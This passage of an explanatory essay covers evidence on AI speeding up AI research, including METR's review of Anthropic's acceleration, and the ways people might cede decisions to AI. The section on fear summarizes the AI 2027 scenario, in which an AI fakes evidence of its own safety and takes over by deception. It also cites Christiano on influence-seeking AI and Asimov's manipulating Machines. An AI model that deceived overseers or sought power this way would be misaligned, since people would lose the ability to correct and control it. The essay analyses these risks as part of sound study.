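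If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 89% as long as the last, so progress becomes three times as fast as at the start only after some ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement. If r is 3.6, each doubling takes 61% as long as the last. If r is 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long, and progress keeps slowing. Davidson and Houlden also let r fall as software approaches its limits. They put the chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. These estimates come from a model whose inputs are judgements, and the main input is a guess about how closely progress in image recognition resembles progress in AI research generally.

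### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

AIs that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to think. A million copies of a brilliant researcher sharing one computer cluster would spend much of their time waiting to use it.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, for example by choosing them better or learning more from small ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips. At 0.7, with both inputs equally important to begin with, an infinite supply of researchers would raise output only about fivefold. Above 1, researchers alone could raise output without limit.

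Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this number from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their basic model gave 2.6, which would allow the self-improvement loop to continue. They then assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest current models, and so need more computing power as models grow. The estimate dropped to about zero, which would stop the loop. The answer depends almost entirely on whether results from small models carry over to large ones, which can't be determined from a few dozen data points about company budgets.

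Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a middle case, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tadepalli (2026) borrows the same formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The formula sets no ceiling on how far extra labour can speed up progress, but it gives labour less weight. Doubling the pace by adding only labour takes 3.5 times as much labour. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if r exceeds about 1.8, which is above Davidson and Houlden's median. However, more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If the compute needed for each experiment fell as fast as the compute needed to run each AI researcher, the threshold for r would return to 1.

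*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines the same problem in whole economies where machines gradually take over more tasks. If machines do every task involved in finding ideas, and existing ideas make new ones easier to find, the paper's equations give infinite output in finite time. If even a few essential tasks still need people, growth can stay ordinary. For example, tractors and fertilizer made food so cheap that farming shrank to a few percent of rich economies, and further advances in farming now barely affect total growth. A research laboratory that automates nine tenths of its work and leaves the last tenth at its old speed can become at most ten times as fast.

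In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was heading for such a take-off. In his model, this depends on whether computing can replace other inputs, or other things people want to buy, with an elasticity above 1. If it can, the share of spending or income that goes to computing should rise as computing gets cheaper, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data end well before AI could write software, so they are better evidence of how slowly an economy absorbs new technology than of what happens inside an AI company. Software efficiency could rise a thousandfold in a company's data centres before much of the gain appeared in the national accounts.

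### Measuring what AI can do

The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR put models from the weak GPT-2 onwards on one chart by combining three sets of tasks, which range from those that take a person a second to those that take a full working day.

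Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. By spring 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond that. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later lowered some recent results by up to a fifth, and other 2026 estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

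A p above 1 would make the doubling time fall, but other things can too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch's researchers attribute it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. AI was doing little AI research then, so the speed-up probably came from a human idea.

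The shape of the curve also depends on the measure used, as it did with chess ratings. The blogger gleech points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows linear improvement, while one of METR's main sets of software tasks shows exponential improvement over the same years. On a third measure, ADeLe, growth was faster than exponential but has slowed and may now be linear. You can't estimate p from any of these curves without knowing how its scale relates to the ability to do AI research.

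### Measuring how much AI speeds up work

A more direct approach is to measure whether people work faster with AI. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers do 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster.

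When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, the programmers who came back took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR's researchers think the real gain is larger, because the programmers and tasks that AI helps most tended to drop out of the experiment. Future trials will have the same problem, because fewer programmers will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

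Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates. Respondents to METR's May 2026 survey thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by about 1.3 in March 2025 and by about 2 a year later. METR calls such surveys flawed because people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately, and participants' estimates in its first experiment were far off.

METR also studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. Each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest. METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 record to improve, with up to $10,000 of computing each. The task is close to the kind of work that matters for r, and its clear score should suit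 AI. But it is one small problem that people had already worked on heavily, and newer models have come out since.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says of fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

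Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate how the eightfold increase in code affected research. The answer depends heavily on the work that isn't coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on that work, and each new piece of code requires as much of it as before, even instant coding could only double their output. Eight times as much code would then have to include a lot that nobody would have bothered to write before. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

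In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research people and AI each do. The share that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they may misjudge who led a piece of work. The share also does not measure speed, since a laboratory could hand a quarter of its projects to AI and find that they take just as long. Anthropic reported that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration.

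### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A factor of two matters to Anthropic because it is a threshold in the company's safety policy. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Reaching it commits the company to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development.

METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the evidence did not support the company's conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic let METR's researchers study internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interview about 15 members of staff.

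In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR thinks Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

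This result depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had scores for three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, you could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated the slope at 1.7, and the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9. Both figures estimate the same slope from different data, so they don't show that the slope itself is still rising.

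Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes other weaknesses that METR named. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In informal polls, staff said they worked about 12 times as fast with the latest model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Greenblatt's formula supports that caution, because it implies that 12 times as much labour with the same computing power should make software progress almost four times as fast, and METR saw nothing close to that.

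### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but calls this figure very uncertain. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it has lasted.

Karthik Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes the 80% figure. Training compute is the computing power used to build the final model. Researchers use separate computing power to test ideas, and a company would have good reason to buy more of it if its researchers suddenly had more ideas to test. Assuming that Anthropic did so in proportion, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He infers the extra computing power from this incentive, not from Anthropic's accounts. And if the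 company bought the chips because of AI, whether to credit the AI or the chips is partly an accounting choice. The distinction matters more for predicting future progress. Chips cost money and take time to make, so a loop that needs a growing supply of them will run more slowly than one that needs only better software.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

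The public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That's a fair reason, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Its team disagreed about parts of the evidence.

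Redactions had already mattered in Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

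The Chinese outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), reports on a stock market filing of 2 November in which Anthropic said it expected that it might soon reach its threshold. The company also admitted that it had not noticed earlier jumps in research speed when they happened. By 10 November, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, it had revised the filing to treat the threshold as reached. Anthropic's policy counts anticipated accelerations as well as observed ones, so this was a reassessment and not a sudden discovery. The revision still supersedes September's finding of no sustained doubling.

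A doubling is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence of runaway growth. A one-off gain from better tools would also make the line steeper, and one year of scores from a handful of models isn't enough to distinguish that from the early part of the p = 1.5 curve. People also still direct the work, whereas the r = 1 dividing line applies when AI does all the research. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A second doubling that took less time than the first, without a matching increase in chips, would be evidence of runaway growth.

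### What forecasters expect

Current forecasts range from next year to the second half of the century, partly because people are predicting different events.

The shortest timelines extend Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd's reading of the automation figures, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first, but Aghion and his co-authors give reasons to expect that they will be harder. However, forecasters have also underestimated the pace. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

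The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. In recent updates, its two main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have given median dates between 2028 and the early 2030s. Coding is narrower than research as a whole, because a person or another AI would still have to choose the experiments.

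In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system would have to pass a version of the Turing test, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first general AI system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, answer questions across many academic subjects, write difficult programs and assemble a complicated model car. An AI could transform AI research without being able to build the car, so the later date may well come after an intelligence explosion has begun.

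The Forecasting Research Institute gets much later dates from a panel of experts. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The definition explains part of the gap, because a single occupation where AI lags is enough to delay the milestone. The institute has also found that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, and the panel answered six months before METR published its findings at Anthropic.

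## Why people might hand over decisions willingly

Even if AI improves as fast as the shortest forecasts imply, people would still have to choose to give it authority. Samuel Butler imagined how they might do so in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel whose narrator translates the treatise that persuaded a country to destroy most of its machines. The treatise's author fears no existing machine, but he thinks "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", because most people will accept any arrangement that feeds and clothes them better for less money.

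Butler was writing satire, so the treatise may not be his own forecast. It contains three of the causes that later writers rely on: machines do good work, they save effort, and people who neglect them lose to people who don't. Later writers put more weight on two other causes, the complexity of decisions that people can't follow and the fear of what somebody else would do with the same AI.

### A good track record

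Deference often starts with tasks where people can check the answer. Butler's author remarks that calculating machines never drop a figure, and that people turn to a machine whenever they need precision. In Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023), a collection of expert predictions, information scientist Paul Jones writes that the more often automated results please people, the more they trust the automation.

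People's trust in an AI can grow even if the AI doesn't improve. Suppose a tax office's AI decides 1,000 cases a month and gets one in a hundred wrong. Officials who check every case find about ten errors a month. After a good year, they check only one case in twenty and find about one error every two months. The AI makes as many mistakes as before, but a manager who wants to cut the remaining checks can point to a drop of about 95% in recorded errors.

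A conspicuous failure would interrupt this process, and so would more careful record-keeping. An office that checks cases at random and divides the errors by the number checked will still find an error rate of about 1%, given enough months. But even an accurate record covers only the kinds of decision the AI has already made, so ten thousand correct tax refunds are little evidence of how it would handle a banking crisis.

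### Convenience

People also hand over decisions they could make just as well themselves, because deciding takes effort. Jones points out that users can override a search engine's default settings but mostly don't, and that drivers generally follow their navigation system's directions.

The habit gets harder to break as people lose the skill and the alternatives disappear. Drivers who always follow a navigation system never learn the roads, and eventually petrol stations stop selling maps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect something similar in whole professions. If students and employers think that AI will soon do a job, they stop paying for training, and the shortage of trained people can make AI necessary before it does the job well. Butler's author describes a more extreme dependence, estimating that people who lost every machine, and all knowledge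 of how to make one, would be extinct in six weeks.

Jamais Cascio, a futurist who also contributed to the Elon University collection, thinks people will often not notice what they have given up. They will choose freely from a list of options, but an AI will have drawn up the list and left out whatever it could not represent or judged obviously wrong. He also describes a less common case in which a society knows it isn't in control and doesn't mind, because it has seen how badly people make long-term decisions.

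In the mid-2022 survey behind the collection, 56% of the experts who responded expected that AI systems in 2035 would not be designed to let people easily control most of the decisions made with them. The experts chose whether to take part, so the figure is only a rough guide to expert opinion at the time, before ChatGPT came out.

Designers could reduce the influence of convenience by making users choose instead of accepting a default, and employers could make staff practise doing the work themselves, as aviation regulators encourage pilots to do by flying by hand. Henry Brady, a political scientist at Berkeley, expects great demand for ways to keep people in control of the most important decisions, and gives bail and parole as examples of decisions that people already treat with special care. A bad decision in these cases visibly hurts someone. Convenience has more influence over the thousands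 of small choices that nobody thinks are worth keeping under human control.

### Problems too complex to follow

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. He thought intellectuals would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. He did not explain why anyone would let the machines take control, so people in his prediction could be giving up control willingly or losing it against their will.

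Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) offers an explanation. Four great computers, the Machines, plan the world economy. Engineers built them by using one computer to design a more complicated one, ten times over, so nobody can check their reasoning directly. When small things go wrong, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a steel company producing too much, the head of the world government suspects that the Machines' opponents are disobeying instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines allowed for the disobedience and are using these small failures to push their opponents out of influential positions. The Machines don't explain themselves because doing so might hurt people.

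The officials in the story still hold office, but humanity has lost its say in its own future. The head of government finds this horrible, while Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful. Her optimism depends on a law against harming humanity that is built into every Machine, and Asimov could simply assume that the law worked.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a darker version to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy quotes a passage that he read in a book by Kurzweil before learning that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with homemade bombs. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Society would meanwhile become so complicated that only machines could keep it running, and turning them off would amount to suicide. He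 did not expect people to give machines power deliberately, or machines to seize it. Joy condemned the crimes but saw some merit in this argument. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) pointed out that the quotation drew much of the attention, although Joy's main worry was technology that copies itself destructively.

Kaczynski describes a cycle in which machines manage the economy in ways that people could not, which makes it more complex and harder for people to manage, so they depend on the machines more. Kulveit and colleagues give a legal example, in which AI drafts laws so intricate that citizens need AI to tell them what the laws require.

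At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked what would happen if a future ChatGPT became so capable that the president of the United States could not do better than follow its recommendations, but could not really understand them either. He imagined being in the same position himself. Even if every leader were right to follow the advice every time, and nobody had bad intentions, society would still have transferred a large part of its decision-making to a system that nobody understands.

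However, people can keep control of things they don't understand. Most voters can't follow a central bank's economic models, but they notice when prices rise, and they can elect a government that appoints someone else to run it. This works as long as the results arrive reasonably soon and people can measure them independently. It works badly when a decision's effects take thirty years to appear, or when the AI that makes the decision also compiles the statistics. A government could require AI to recommend only what it can explain to a person, but the government would then have to turn down some better options, and a rival government might not.

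### Competition

Butler's author says that machines cannot struggle with one another, so they have got people to do it for them, and whoever fails to improve his machines falls behind. The same pressure can make organizations delegate to AI even when all of them would rather not. Suppose two rival firms each choose whether to keep people in charge of decisions or delegate them to AI. The table gives their profits, with the first firm's listed first.

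| | Second firm keeps people deciding | Second firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps people deciding** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First firm delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second firm keeps its people, the first firm earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by delegating. If the second firm delegates, the first earns 1 by keeping its people and 2 by delegating. Delegating earns the first firm 1 more in both cases, and the second firm faces the same payoffs. Both therefore delegate and earn 2 each, though they would have earned 3 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has misled the firms, and they would make the same choice even if they understood the whole table.

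Delegating decisions to AI also becomes harder and more expensive to reverse each year, because firms stop employing the people who used to make them.

A firm would keep people in charge if delegating cost it more than 1, whether through a tax, expensive mistakes by the AI, or the loss of customers who want to deal with a person. The firms might also reach an agreement. Suppose they compete every year, and each promises to keep people in charge until the other delegates, and then to delegate permanently. A firm that breaks the agreement gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is more profitable if the firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But each firm has to be able to tell whether the other has delegated, which is difficult because a manager who signs whatever the AI recommends looks much like one who makes the decisions.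 The agreement also fails if a single year's lead is enough to drive the other firm out of business.

Whether the firms delegate voluntarily depends on the definition of "voluntary". The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a person with only bad options still chooses voluntarily, provided that the people who limited her options acted within their rights. By that standard both firms act voluntarily, since each has a right to compete. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti objects that a choice isn't voluntary if somebody makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. On her account, the answer depends on what a profit of 1 means for the firm. The firm delegates voluntarily if it means slower growth, but not if it means bankruptcy. Both accounts apply to each firm's own decision, and neither firm chose the outcome in which both delegate.

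The table also covers only the two firms. Customers may well gain when both delegate, because competition turns the firms' savings into lower prices. Employees may lose their jobs without having had a choice.

### Fear of what others would do

A government might delegate to AI even if it has no wish to get ahead of anyone. Swapping the 3 and the 4 in the table shows how this differs from ordinary competition. Each side now gets 4 if both keep people in charge and only 3 if it alone delegates, so a government that trusts its rival to keep people in charge will do the same. If it thinks the rival will delegate with probability p, keeping people in charge is worth 4 − 3p on average and delegating is worth 3 − p, so it delegates when p is above one half.

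The fear can then become self-fulfilling. One side prepares to delegate as a precaution. The other notices, raises its estimate of p, and makes its own preparations, which alarm the first. Inspectors who could show each government that the other was holding back would solve this problem. The two firms would need a penalty as well as inspectors.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how fear might combine with the other causes. In one of the scenario's two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI is misaligned. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. The AI designs a successor, Agent-5, and the company gives cabinet members, generals and powerful members of Congress access to it. They find it better than any human adviser at explaining complicated issues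 and at getting them what they want, and most talk to it for hours every day. The few who refuse lose out to rivals who use it.

China's leader, afraid of both the AI and the Americans, offers large concessions for a pause. The US president refuses because his side is winning. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AIs make the same case about the US in Beijing. The generals are uncomfortable about taking humans out of the loop but do it anyway. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, and the authorities almost always give it.

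Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that much of this is guesswork. In their story, the officials believe they are only delegating, but Agent-5 has faked the evidence of its safety and takes over by deception. That makes the story weak evidence about what would happen with an honest AI. But most of the officials' motives don't depend on the deception. An honest adviser could be just as useful, refusing it could be just as bad for an official's career, and China would still be close behind.

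Some people's fear has a different object, and they would rather have an AI in power than whichever human ended up controlling it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early account of how people could lose control through many separate acts of delegation. He argued that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which is often only a stand-in for what they want. As AI became more powerful, institutions would seem increasingly successful even as they served people less. Christiano also feared that training would produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake.

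Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if no AI seeks power. In their view, economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because none of them could work without people. AI that replaces people would end that dependence and weaken people's ability to steer.

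The argument is clearest for the economy. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, competition pushes companies to use it, and less of their revenue goes to workers. If companies also let AI choose their investments and suppliers, more and more of the economy consists of AI-run companies supplying one another with things like computing equipment.

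In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. There might be little warning, because in the paper's illustration wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete.

Kulveit and colleagues see culture as a competition among beliefs and customs to spread. Until now these could spread only through people, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI can already write songs and essays, recommend them, and keep people company. As it does more of this, ideas will succeed partly because they are easy for AI to produce and pass on, and they may change too fast for people to learn which are harmful.

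The paper's example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that appeared in early 2023. Conversations that users shared became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney did little damage, and companies now usually adjust their models to keep it from appearing, so the case illustrates people correcting a problem as much as people losing control of culture.

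States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence pushed rulers to share power and pay for schools. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do either. If AI also did the work of the police and the army, there would be no officers or soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant.

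The evidence that governments pay less attention to citizens they need less comes from states that live on oil revenue, where this often happens. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its people at all.

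Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state's remedy for a failing economy can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. That number is Critch's personal judgement. The paper describes how this could happen but gives no way to calculate how likely it is.

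### Whether anyone would stop it

One objection is that aligned AI would warn its owners. If a company's directors were about to delegate so much that they no longer mattered, an AI that shared their aims would tell them and suggest a way out. Such a warning would help directors who hadn't been paying attention. But the two firms in the table are driven by competition and already know they are heading for the worse result, so a warning would help them only if they could also make a binding agreement.

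AI might also help people protect their interests. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates to represent people, and better tools for bargaining. But a company's AI serves the company, so one aligned with the directors would not necessarily protect former employees who have lost influence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that society would stay so passive. He objects that theories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also argue, organize and fight back, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A false rumour that a bank is failing, for example, can cause a run that ruins it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of a technological singularity could likewise be enough on its own to cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. AI development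 might then slow, reverse or take different paths in different countries.

He is right that Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong the resistance would be, but they do discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against overly autonomous AI. They expect these measures to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries that adopted strict rules might also fall behind those that didn't.

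The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a government fears unrest partly because its soldiers may refuse to suppress it. People will lose most of this power once AI no longer depends on their work. Jedlička's upheaval would therefore be most likely to change the outcome if it came early, when the harm was still mostly a prediction. Even then it might not help, because people afraid of a foreign rival could demand more AI.

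The last objection is that AI systems are property, so however much work they do, the profits belong to human shareholders, who can vote to replace the managers or switch the machines off. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that ownership doesn't preserve power when an economy is changing quickly. The English landed aristocracy had most of the advantages at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost its power to entrepreneurs.

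Simple arithmetic supports him. If a family's investments grow by 5% a year in an economy that grows by 20%, after twenty years the family is more than two and a half times as rich, but its share of total wealth has fallen by about 93%. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because many aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations, and shareholders in the fastest-growing AI companies would keep up. But most people own little that would grow at that rate. Even a large shareholder's legal rights depend on courts and police to enforce them, which is a weaker guarantee if the courts and police also run on AI.

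## Who defers to AI now, and who wants to go further

Millions of people now ask AI what they should do, but very few have had the chance to let it govern them. Psychologists began studying deference to machines well before chatbots existed, by testing whether people would rely on simple statistical models. Their two best-known results seem to contradict each other.

### Experiments on advice from machines

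In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey report five studies in which people could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do in their degree. Participants chose whether the bonus would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or of a person, often themselves. Those who had first watched the model make practice forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They had seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

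Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received some advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved about 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and about 30% of the way towards the people's. The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave little weight to advice from either source, which made their forecasts less accurate.

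Two differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and they could take as much or as little of its advice as they liked, whereas Dietvorst's had to let the model decide everything or nothing. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his co-authors let some people adjust the model's forecasts slightly. About a third of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and about three quarters chose it when they could. People may therefore be more willing to delegate if they keep even a little control over the result.

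A human check does not always improve decisions. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding AI raised performance by about 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, while adding a person lowered it by about 0.54 when the AI was better.

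The experiments reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues give people a reason other than laziness to defer to AI. Once an AI clearly beats people at a task, a human reviewer who overrules it will make the results worse on average. But the experiments were all published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most involved choosing among fixed options with a known right answer. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone.

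### Accepting answers and taking personal advice

Chatbots answer almost any question fluently, even when they are wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested how people use such answers. They gave 1,372 people puzzles with tempting wrong answers and an AI assistant they could consult. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant answered correctly. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants scored 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

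Shaw and Nave's term for this, "cognitive surrender", makes it sound more foolish than their figures suggest. Access to the assistant raised scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 15 when it was wrong, so it raises the average score as long as the assistant is right more than 37.5% of the time. Good chatbots are right far more often than that on puzzles like these. The danger is that people can't tell which answers are wrong, so they wouldn't notice if the assistant got worse or somebody altered it.

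In *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 people to conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some discussed their health, career or relationships for 20 minutes, while a control group talked about hobbies. Of those who received personal advice, 75% later reported following it. Two to three weeks later, the advice group's well-being was no higher than the control group's. Participants reported their own behaviour, and much of the advice may have been what they already meant to do, so 75% is probably too high an estimate of the chatbot's influence.

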